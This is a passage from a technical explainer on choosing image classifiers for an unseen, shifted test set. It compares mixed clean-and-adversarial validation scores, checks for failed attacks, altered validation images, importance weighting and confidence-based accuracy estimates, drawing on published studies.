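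Adversarial accuracy was more useful for predicting accuracy on corrupted images. The two correlated strongly, so adversarial images may help if the hidden test consists of noisy or blurred copies of familiar pictures. Networks that resisted attacks on familiar images also tended to resist them on shifted ones. For natural shifts, the best predictor was accuracy on other shifted datasets, which did add information beyond ordinary accuracy. A developer without such data can use the pretrained network's ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning, which was among the strongest remaining predictors after the adjustment and can be measured without running any attacks.

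### Adversarial images as a check for overfitting

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) also evaluates models on adversarial versions of held-out images, but to estimate accuracy under P, not Q. Its method detects whether a model has overfitted to a test set when no fresh sample from P is available.

They perturb the images that the model classifies correctly, leave the others alone, and then give each error a weight that cancels the effect of the attack. Suppose the model misclassifies one image, and the attack turns two other images into that same picture. The picture now appears three times, so each error gets a weight of one third, and the total is one error, as before. In general, with m images, the estimate is

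$$\widehat{R}_g(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\,f(g(x_i))\neq y_i\,]\;h_g(g(x_i))$$

where g is the attack and h_g(x) is how likely the image x is under P, relative to how likely it is after the attack.

If the model is independent of the test images, the weighted estimate and the ordinary error rate both equal the true error rate on average, so a large gap between them suggests overfitting. The weights are hard to compute for arbitrary perturbations, so Werpachowski and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures by shifting them a few pixels, which should leave a picture about as likely as before. They correctly detected that VGG16 and ResNet-50 had overfitted to their training images, but found no sign of overfitting to the ImageNet test images.

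The mixed score leaves out these weights. Its adversarial part counts every successful attack as a full error, so S is usually well below the model's accuracy under P. S does not estimate accuracy under Q either. In the invented example, B's score of 69.8 happens to be close to its 66% accuracy on the hidden test, but setting λ = 0.5 would lower the score to 60.5 without any change to the model or the test.

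## How can the mixed validation score mislead?

The choice of attack, perturbation budget ε or weight λ can give the wrong model the best mixed validation score, even if more robust models tend to do better on the hidden test.

### Ordinary models near zero

Of these three invented candidates, only C has had adversarial training, and a strong attack brings the other two almost to zero:

| Model | Clean validation (%) | Under attack (%) | Hidden test (%) |
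|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 68 |
| B | 78 | 1 | 72 |
| C | 64 | 40 | 52 |

B is the best model on the hidden test, but it never has the highest mixed score:

$$S_A=80-80\lambda,\qquad S_B=78-77\lambda,\qquad S_C=64-24\lambda$$

A has the highest mixed score when λ is below 16/56, or about 0.286, and C has the highest above that. B never leads, and it overtakes A only at λ = 0.667, where C is 21 points ahead of both. A developer who raises λ past 0.286, hoping for a more robust model, switches from A, which is 4 points worse than B on the hidden test, to C, which is 20 points worse than B.

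In a plot of adversarial against clean accuracy, only models on the outer edge of the group can have the highest weighted average. The line from A to C passes through 5% adversarial accuracy at B's clean accuracy of 78%. B would therefore need adversarial accuracy above 5% to have the highest average at some weight.

A real network's adversarial accuracy can fall to zero at a small perturbation budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. Its adversarial accuracy was 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

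Small differences between ordinary networks' low adversarial scores can also favour the wrong model. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added up each model's accuracy over six attack budgets and expressed it as a percentage of what the best adversarially trained networks achieved. Under ℓ∞ attacks, SqueezeNet scored 5.2, ResNet-50 2.7 and a large ResNeXt-101 2.5. Their clean accuracies on the same 100 ImageNet classes were in the opposite order, at 84.1%, 94.2% and 95.9%. A ResNet-50 with the mildest adversarial training, at a budget of 1/255, scored 46.4. The adversarial part of the mixed score therefore clearly separates adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, but is little help in judging which ordinary network is better.

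If a smaller attack budget left A, B and C with accuracies of 30%, 45% and 58%, B would have the highest mixed score for any λ between 0.12 and 0.52. A developer can also rank ordinary and adversarially trained candidates separately. Neither step helps unless the candidates' order under the weak attack is related to their order on the hidden test.

### Images made against one model

A fixed set of adversarial images disadvantages candidates that resemble the model used to generate it. The same can happen with unmodified photographs when one model determines which ones a test contains, as in ImageNet-A.

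Hendrycks and colleagues filtered ImageNet-A with two versions of ResNet-50. They showed each network ten crops of every photograph and discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they then limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 images. Finally, they chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the networks' filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on confusions, and 80 entered the dataset.

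Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and found that the trend bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models below that point scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above it scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. AlexNet scores 1.8% on ImageNet-A and a newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.2%, although ResNet-50 is about 20 points more accurate on ImageNet. A validation set of this kind can't rank models below the bend, and it exaggerates small differences between models above it.

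We can't tell from the bend how much a model loses by resembling ResNet-50. Replacing ResNet-50's building blocks with a newer design, Res2Net, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 14.6%. But on the steep part of the trend, about 1.5 points of extra ImageNet accuracy would explain a gain that large. ImageNet-A's photographs were also hard for every family of networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

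Perturbed images probably favour models unlike the source model more strongly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Su and colleagues, which found that most ℓp perturbations transfer only within one family of models. If the perturbations were made using a ResNet, a vision transformer may classify most of the images correctly only because the perturbations don't transfer to it. Using source models from several families reduces this bias.

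Selecting images by difficulty creates a further problem, because the average score then depends on how many hard images the set contains. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, separate the two by writing accuracy as

$$\mathrm{acc}(f)=\sum_h p(h)\,\mathrm{acc}(f\mid h)$$

where h is a level of difficulty, p(h) is the share of images at that level, and acc(f | h) is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy images and 45% of hard ones right. Its accuracy is 85% if a fifth of the images are hard and 70% if half of them are. A developer who knows acc(f | h) can convert either figure into the other.

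One recommendation is to measure difficulty by the average error of many models and report accuracy at each level. Reweighting these accuracies to estimate accuracy under the original distribution P requires the hard images to be a fair sample of the hard images in P. Hand-picked photographs from other websites and perturbed copies don't meet this condition, so reweighting them can't recover accuracy under P.

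### Attacks that fail

A model can also score well under attack because the attack misses harmful perturbations near the input. PGD needs a gradient that shows how to raise the loss, so it can miss these perturbations when the gradient is zero or misleading. This problem is called gradient masking.

A developer can inflate the measured adversarial accuracy by accident. Suppose they multiply the outputs of a network's last layer by 1,000. Every image keeps its predicted label, so clean accuracy and true adversarial accuracy stay the same. But where the correct class led by 5, it now leads by 5,000, and the gradient of the usual loss is around e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the measured adversarial accuracy is close to the clean accuracy. Rounding a network's internal values to a few fixed levels has a similar effect, because a tiny change in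 the pixels usually leaves the rounded values unchanged.

Choosing the candidate with the highest score makes a failed attack more likely to affect the choice. If the attack works on 49 candidates and fails on one, that one's overstated adversarial accuracy will probably give it the highest score. The overstatement can also be large. On one published defence, three attacks gave adversarial accuracies of 32.3%, 8.2% and 0.7%.

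Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a check called the binarization test. It modifies the model so that a harmful perturbation certainly exists, and then measures how often the attack finds one:

1. Take a clean image. Sample many points well inside the region that the budget allows, and one or more points on its edge.
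2. Run all the points through the network and record the features just before the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner points from the edge points, and continue only if it separates them perfectly. Each edge point is now an adversarial example for the clean image.
4. Attack the modified network with the same attack and settings as in the original evaluation.
5. Repeat for many images. The test score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.
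6. Try the same number of random perturbations. If they succeed about as often, the test is too easy to be informative.

They applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations were all faulty, and it flagged eleven. In one case, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. The code had let batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defence's adversarial accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. With λ = 0.5, this overestimate would have added about 30 points to the mixed score.

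The two faulty evaluations that passed show the test's limits. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the model's own answer instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified network makes no mistakes on clean images, so the test could not reveal this flaw. In the other evaluation, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time and the researchers couldn't make the test harder, so an attack could pass and still be too weak.

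A developer doesn't need to run the test on every candidate. Zimmermann and colleagues consider adversarial training and its variants the only general-purpose defences that had withstood stronger attacks, so a high adversarial accuracy without adversarial training is the most suspicious result.

### Training and tuning against the same attack

Even a sound attack becomes less informative once developers have trained or tuned their models against it. Kang and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-UA, a set of six attacks that they reserve for evaluation. One is an ℓ1 attack, one bends the image, one alters its compressed JPEG form, and the other three add optimised fog, optimised snow or patterned noise.

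They trained ResNet-50s against ℓ∞ attacks of different sizes on 100 ImageNet classes. In both score columns, 100 means as robust as the best networks trained against the attack in question:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
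| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness to both the familiar and unseen attacks improved as the perturbation size used in training increased to 4/255. From 4/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points, while the score on unseen attacks fell by almost 5 and clean accuracy by more than 9. Someone choosing a network by the equal average of clean accuracy and the ℓ∞ score would select the one trained at 16/255, but would select the one trained at 4/255 if the score on unseen attacks replaced the ℓ∞ score.

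Risse and colleagues found another possible sign of this problem. They plotted the errors of two networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, one on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing. Both curves changed slope near 0.1. Training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond that distance without making the networks much more robust to larger perturbations.

An ℓ∞ score can also understate improvements in other kinds of robustness. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, raised ResNet-50's average score on the unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, but its ℓ∞ score by only 3.4 points. Clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training against ℓ2 attacks raised the unseen-attack score much more, from 14.0 to as much as 50.7, but clean accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.8%.

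A developer can hold some attacks out of training, just as they hold out data. The mixed score should use an attack that none of the candidates were trained against, and a final check should use another that played no part in training the candidates or choosing between them.

### Missing changes and wrong labels

Small ℓp perturbations don't include new viewpoints, backgrounds or styles, and the mixed score can favour a model that relies more on backgrounds. Increasing the perturbation budget to try to cover more of the hidden test can change what a picture shows. The perturbed copy keeps its original label, so a model is then marked wrong for recognising the new object and right for ignoring the change.

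Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced such changes on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the most similar training image of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit:

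| ℓ∞ budget | Changed by the program (%) | Changed by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee: for 87% of test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its answer from the original label. On the 100 images the program made within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's labels on only 63%. On the hand-made images, they matched on 12%. The guarantee is correct, but it also means that the network will keep the original label for some images in which the digit has really changed.

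An ordinary network did better than adversarially trained networks on images whose label had changed. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, it agreed with people on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. Training with larger budgets made networks worse at recognising the new digits. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced this loss of accuracy, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one.

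These budgets are far larger than the usual 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where changed labels are probably rare. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that labels begin to change not far above those usual budgets. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Brightening a photograph evenly by 10% of the pixel range leaves the object recognisable, but it is also a change of about 25/255, so any ℓ∞ budget that allows it also allows the perturbations that fool people.

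A better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a computer could use it to classify every image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

A developer can ask people to label a sample of the perturbed images and reduce the perturbation budget if their labels often differ from the original ones. This prevents wrong labels but does not add the missing viewpoints, backgrounds and styles.

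### The choice of λ and ε

Within the range where labels stay the same, the budget can still decide which model wins. Risse and colleagues compared four networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10. Two of the training methods use margin regularisation, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. The table gives adversarial accuracy for three ℓ∞ budgets, all within the range that researchers commonly use:

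| Training | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | **62** | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss | 57 | **43** | **27** |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

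*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes comparing models by their robustness curves. For each perturbation size ε, a robustness curve shows the share of images that a model gets wrong either without perturbation or under some perturbation of size ε or less. If one model's curve is lower everywhere, that model is more robust at every ε. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on ε, and the developer still doesn't know which ε is relevant to the hidden test.

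The same perturbation budget can also allow a stronger attack on some images than on others. Suppose a developer halves the contrast of every picture by moving each pixel value halfway towards mid-grey. This loses no information except through rounding, but a perturbation of 8/255 on the new images corresponds to one of 16/255 on the originals, so the attack is twice as strong.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, measured effects of this kind on CIFAR-10. They altered all the images, trained new networks on the altered versions, and attacked the adversarially trained ones with a budget of 8/255:

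| Images | Ordinary training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values closer to mid-grey | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| Original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| Pixel values much closer to 0 and 1 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

The clean accuracy of the ordinary networks changed by about two points, while adversarial accuracy ranged from 33% to 79%. Gamma correction, a standard brightness adjustment, similarly left the clean accuracy of ordinary networks almost the same but considerably changed both the clean and adversarial accuracy of adversarially trained ones. Ding and colleagues tested two possible explanations, the distance between classes and how far pixel values can move, but neither fully accounted for the results.

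The experiment shows that a value of λ chosen on one dataset may not suit another. If the ordinary network scores zero under attack, the adversarially trained one gets the higher mixed score when λ exceeds 0.18 on the original images and 0.33 on the greyer ones. A developer who always used 0.25 would therefore choose adversarial training for the original images and ordinary training for the greyer ones. Because the networks were retrained for each version, the experiment doesn't show that brightening one validation set would reorder a fixed group of candidates.

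### Checking rank transfer first

A developer can find out whether a mixed score improves selection by testing it on natural shifts with known labels. This check matters because a second signal can make selection worse, as Nagarsekar and colleagues found on one of their protein tasks. It could go like this:

1. Collect several naturally shifted test sets, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Compute the clean and adversarial accuracies on the classes that each one shares with the validation set.
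2. Choose the attack, ε and λ using some of these sets, and keep the others out of all tuning.
3. Rank the candidates by clean accuracy alone and by the mixed score.
4. On each untouched set, compute the rank correlation of both rankings with the candidates' actual accuracy.
5. Compute the shortfall of each ranking's first choice against the best candidate.

For the three invented models A, B and C, the clean ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the hidden test and a shortfall of 4 points. With λ = 0.5, the mixed score ranks them C, A, B, the reverse of their order on the hidden test, so the correlation falls to −1 and the shortfall rises to 20 points.

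Three models are too few to check whether the mixed score has an advantage. Even with 50 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.14 by chance. The developer can resample the images and the candidate models to see whether the advantage persists. Very weak models should be left out because including them would raise both correlations.

The choice of test sets also affects what the check can reveal. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and it accounts for 95% of the variation on ObjectNet among Taori and colleagues' ordinarily trained models. On these test sets, a mixed score has little room to predict better than clean accuracy, but it can still predict worse. ImageNet-A is a poor choice if many of the candidates lie below its bend. If the mixed score predicts better only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the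 developer has a reason to use it for a hidden test of drawings, but should choose by clean accuracy for a hidden test of new photographs.

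## What else can stand in for a hidden test set?

Attacking the validation images is one way to make validation more like a shifted test. The other options depend on whether the developer has only images from the training source, labelled images from elsewhere, or images from the test source itself.

### Ordinary image alterations

A developer with images from a single source can blur, recolour or distort the validation images instead of attacking them. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, did this with all 76 alterations in a public software library, which sorts them into ten groups such as blur, contrast, weather and artistic effects. The new set contains ten versions of each validation image, one for each group, made with an alteration chosen at random from that group. The developer can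 then test every candidate on the same images without computing gradients.

Many developers also train on altered images. A network that trained on blurred pictures may do well on a blurred validation set without coping any better with an unfamiliar shift. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore keep the two uses apart:

1. Train each candidate with alterations from half of the groups, and validate it on alterations from the other half.
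2. Swap the halves, then train and validate again.
3. Choose the candidate with the best average of the two validation accuracies.
4. Train the chosen candidate again with all ten groups.

This roughly doubles the training time. Without the separation, validation overestimated the accuracy of methods that had trained on the same alterations.

The altered images predicted test accuracy much better than the originals did. Across several variants of Efthymiadis and colleagues' own method, the rank correlation with test accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.86 on PACS, from 0.66 to 0.79 on Mini-DomainNet (a smaller version of DomainNet) and from −0.15 to 0.85 on a collection of digit datasets. The table gives the test accuracy of the variant that each validation set selected. The last column shows the result of choosing on the test set itself:

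| Training images and hidden test | Network | Standard validation (%) | Altered validation (%) | Best possible choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs, then art, cartoons and sketches | ResNet-18 | 51.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| PACS | Vision transformer | 68.7 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Mini-DomainNet: photographs, then clip art, paintings and sketches | ResNet-18 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Mini-DomainNet | AlexNet | 39.8 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
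| NICO++: photographs in one setting, then in five others | ResNet-18 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Digits: MNIST, then four other datasets | LeNet | 72.5 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Camelyon17: three hospitals, then two others | ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

On average, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 64.5%, a relative gain of 15.4%. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate of one variant, accuracy rose by 1.0 point, a relative gain of 1.6%. In that test, choosing the learning rate with the altered images instead of the originals lowered accuracy on NICO++ by 0.1 points.

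The altered images predict test accuracy better than the originals partly because they are hard enough to separate models that tie on the originals. PACS has only 1,670 photographs, a tenth of which form the standard validation set, and seven variants of the vision transformer tied on that set. A set with only one altered copy of each image also predicted test accuracy much better than the originals, so the larger number of images does not explain the advantage.

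These correlations seem to conflict with the result of Wenzel and colleagues, who found that accuracy on corrupted images added almost nothing to ordinary accuracy as a predictor. The difference may come from which networks were compared. Many of the variants in the table trained on outlines of the objects as well as on the images, which helps with drawings and with pictures whose texture has changed. The alterations also remove or change texture, so the same variants do well on them. The networks that Wenzel and colleagues compared had no such deliberate difference that corrupted images could reveal. A developer choosing between ordinary networks for a test of new photographs should therefore expect less than the 15.4% gain, as the results on NICO++ also suggest.

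ImageNet-C also separates tuning from testing. Besides its 15 test corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four validation corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in saturation. The validation corruptions come from the same four families as the test corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), so they are a better substitute for the test corruptions than for a natural shift.

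Another possibility is to blend validation images. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization*, adapt mixup, a technique that averages pairs of training examples. They pair two examples of the same class, so the label stays clear:

$$\tilde{x}=a\,x_i+(1-a)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=y_i=y_j$$

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. They argue that these blends cover every mixture of the training domains, and so come closer to the test domain than the original validation set does. This argument is doubtful for images. A mixture of photographs and sketches contains some of each, while averaging the pixels of a photograph and a sketch gives a double exposure that belongs to neither domain.

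The experiments mostly used readings from body-worn motion sensors. On PACS, average accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.0%, but Lu and colleagues changed the training as well as the validation set, so the validation images may explain little of the gain. They acknowledge that direct mixup does not ensure good results on images.

### Labelled images from another source

Real images from a second source contain changes that no software library offers, such as new viewpoints and backgrounds. A developer can keep such a source out of training and use it only for validation, as with the fourth hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS. If every available source is needed for training, the developer can use leave-one-domain-out validation, which holds out each source in turn. This takes a lot of computation, since comparing 20 settings with three sources requires 60 training runs before the final one. Each of those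 runs trains on only two sources, and the best settings for two may differ from the best settings for all three.

A second source is only one example of a new source, however many images it provides. Suppose one candidate is on average 3 points more accurate than another across all hospitals, and the difference is normally distributed between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 points. Even with unlimited images, validation at one randomly chosen hospital identifies the better candidate 69% of the time, and validation at four identifies it 84% of the time. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore usually spread it over several sources, although this helps little if the hidden test differs from all of them in some other way.

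With several training domains, a developer can also measure how differently a network represents them. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, choose the model with the lowest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{domain}}$$

where L_class is the ordinary validation loss and L_domain measures how far the network's internal features differ between domains. With α = 0.2, this selected a more accurate model for 7 of 12 training algorithms on PACS and 8 of 12 on VLCS. The average accuracy over the 12 algorithms hardly moved, falling from 84.4% to 84.0% on PACS and rising from 78.0% to 78.5% on VLCS.

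On the hardest version of Colored MNIST, where colour points to the wrong answer for most test digits, the score helped 9 of the 12 algorithms. The best of them still reached only 15.6% accuracy on this two-class task. Lyu and colleagues also excluded models with very low or fairly high validation loss before applying the score, so their results don't isolate the effect of the domain term.

### Reweighting the validation images

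Developers sometimes have images from the test source but no labels for them. A hospital may have thousands of unexamined slides, for instance. These images show which kinds of picture are common under Q, and importance weighting uses that information to correct validation accuracy. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of image x under P and Q, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]\,\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

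In practice, the developer multiplies each correct answer on the validation set by w(x) and takes the average. Suppose that 90% of the validation pictures show animals by day and 10% by night, while the test has equal shares. Each daytime picture then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night picture a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5:

| Model | Day (%) | Night (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Weighted accuracy (%) |
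|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 83.5 | 77.5 |

Weighting reverses the order and selects B, which is the better model for this test.

The formula is exact under two conditions. An image must have the same probability of each label under P and Q, which statisticians call covariate shift. Every kind of image in the test must also be able to occur in validation, which is called overlap. If the validation set contains no night pictures, we cannot use weights to estimate a model's accuracy on them.

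Poor overlap causes trouble well before it disappears entirely. A common estimate of how many equally weighted images would be as informative as a weighted set is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 10% of 1,000 validation images were taken at night, reweighting them so that night images make up half of the score gives an effective sample size of 360. If only 1% were taken at night, the effective sample size falls to about 40, because ten images account for half of the score.

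Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) found the same problem in engineering data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tested models that predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete, together with a margin of error. One method set its margins using importance weights. When the test conditions lay outside the training range or the operating regime had changed, on average it could not give a finite margin for 85% of test points. Knowing the exact weights did not help, because there were too few relevant examples.

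Lawal and colleagues also checked whether tuning on the original data still helped. Improvements on validation data predicted improvements on the test under a mild shift with overlap, but not under the harder shifts, where the rank correlation was 0.04.

### "Adversarial validation" without perturbations

For photographs, p(x) and q(x) are far too complicated to estimate directly, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The same classifier is the basis of a technique that data scientists call adversarial validation. Despite its name, it involves no adversarial perturbations:

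1. Label every training image 0 and every test image 1, whatever it shows.
2. Train a classifier on some of these images to predict that label.
3. Check on the remaining images how well it tells the two sets apart. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that it gives a random test image a higher score than a random training image. An AUC of 0.5 means that it found no difference, and 1 means perfect separation.
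4. Build the validation set from the labelled images that look most like test images, or give each labelled image a weight.

If the two sets are equally large, an ideal classifier outputs c(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

An image with c(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The developer should keep the images used for validation out of the classifier's training, because a large network can memorise which set an image came from.

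A high AUC shows that the two sets differ, but not that the difference affects accuracy. A classifier might separate them perfectly by how two cameras compress their files, even if the compression has no effect on any candidate's accuracy. The weights would then be close to zero for nearly all validation images, leaving the method too little data to estimate accuracy.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a loss of accuracy can be predicted from how easily a classifier separates ImageNet images from shifted ones using a network's internal features. A linear regression, fitted on synthetic shifts with known labels, converted this measure into a predicted drop in accuracy. For new kinds of synthetic shift, the predictions were far better than assuming no drop, but for natural shifts they were not significantly better than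 that assumption, which was wrong by 23 percentage points on average.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A network's own confidence turned out to be more useful. For each image, a classifier gives every class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of them. If these probabilities were accurate, the average confidence on the test images would equal the accuracy, but networks are usually overconfident, especially under shift. Guillory and colleagues therefore use the change in average confidence (AC) between the two sets, which they call the difference of confidences:

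$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)\approx\mathrm{acc}_P(f)-\left(\mathrm{AC}_P(f)-\mathrm{AC}_Q(f)\right)$$

If a model has 76% validation accuracy and its average confidence falls from 82% on the validation set to 70% on the hidden test set, its estimated test accuracy is 64%. This estimate is correct only if the model is overconfident by the same amount on both sets.

This estimate was off by an average of 7.2 points across 12 networks and six natural shifts, compared with 9.2 for average confidence alone. A regression fitted on synthetic shifts reduced the error to 5.0 points. On ImageNet-A, whose pictures a ResNet-50 had misclassified, the regression's error was 38.9 points because the networks were often confidently wrong.

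Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 validation images right. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 800 of those images exceed, and then counts the test images above the same level. If 650 of 1,000 test images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%. In symbols, the threshold t satisfies

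$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\,s(f(x))<t\,]=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

and the estimated test error is the share of test images with s(f(x)) < t. Here s is the confidence or a related score that uses all the class probabilities (negative entropy). The images above the threshold need not be the ones the model gets right, as long as the two shares match.

Another method trains two copies of a network with different random seeds and uses the share of test images on which they disagree as the estimated error. This can fail if the copies often make the same mistake, as figures from D'Amour and colleagues show. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet's images, which suggests 49% accuracy, but the real accuracy was 26%.

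Garg and colleagues compared these methods after adjusting each network's confidence to fit its validation accuracy. The table gives the average error in points:

| Method | ImageNet, natural shifts | ImageNet, 200 classes, including renditions | FMoW satellite images | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.8 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 29.3 |
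| Importance weighting by confidence | 6.5 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 31.5 |
| Disagreement between two copies | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 29.6 |
| ATC | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 18.3 |

In the last column, the broad classes stay the same but their contents change, as when a network is trained on some kinds of boat and tested on others. ATC is still the best method there, but its error of 18 points is too large for most purposes.

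Garg and colleagues also explain how ATC can work when a spurious feature fails. Suppose a background cue is misleading in 10% of validation images, and a simple classifier gets 40% of those wrong and everything else right. Its error is 4%. In their model, the images with a misleading cue include all the least confident ones, because the cue and the object suggest different labels. ATC therefore sets its threshold so that 4% of the validation images fall below it, all from that group. If the cue is misleading in half of the test images, the error rises to 20%, and so does the share below the threshold. ATC underestimates the error if the objects themselves also change in certain ways, for example if the clearest ones disappear from the test.

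### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every possible shift. Garg and colleagues prove that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy requires an assumption strong enough to determine the correct label probabilities for every test image. In an invented example, half of the validation pictures show wolves and half show dogs. Snow appears behind 90% of the wolves and 40% of the dogs, and a classifier answers "wolf" whenever it finds snow. Its validation accuracy is 75%. Snow appears in 65% of the validation pictures and 80% of the unlabelled test images.

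There are at least two explanations for the extra snow. It may have snowed more, with wolves as common as before in both snowy and snowless pictures, in which case the classifier's accuracy is 72.5%. Or the test may contain more wolves, with each kind of animal appearing in snow as often as before. Wolves would then make up 80% of the pictures, and accuracy would be 84%. The share of snowy pictures is the same in both cases, so the developer has to know something about how the images were gathered to tell them apart.

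Most of these experiments also estimated one network's accuracy on many test sets, whereas a developer has to compare many networks on one test set. An average error of 2 points is small for an estimate, but it can easily reverse the ranking of two candidates that are 1 point apart. The errors would cancel if they were the same for both candidates, but they can depend on how a network was trained. For example, the regression of Guillory and colleagues helped much less for networks trained on synthetic corruptions, and for one of them it was less accurate than average confidence alone.

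### Agreement on the line

In 2022, Christina Baek and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data. Miller and colleagues had found that different networks' validation and shifted accuracies often lie on a straight line after the probit transform. Baek and colleagues observed that when this happens, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other tend to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer with many networks can fit the line to their agreement rates and use it to estimate shifted accuracy from validation accuracy.

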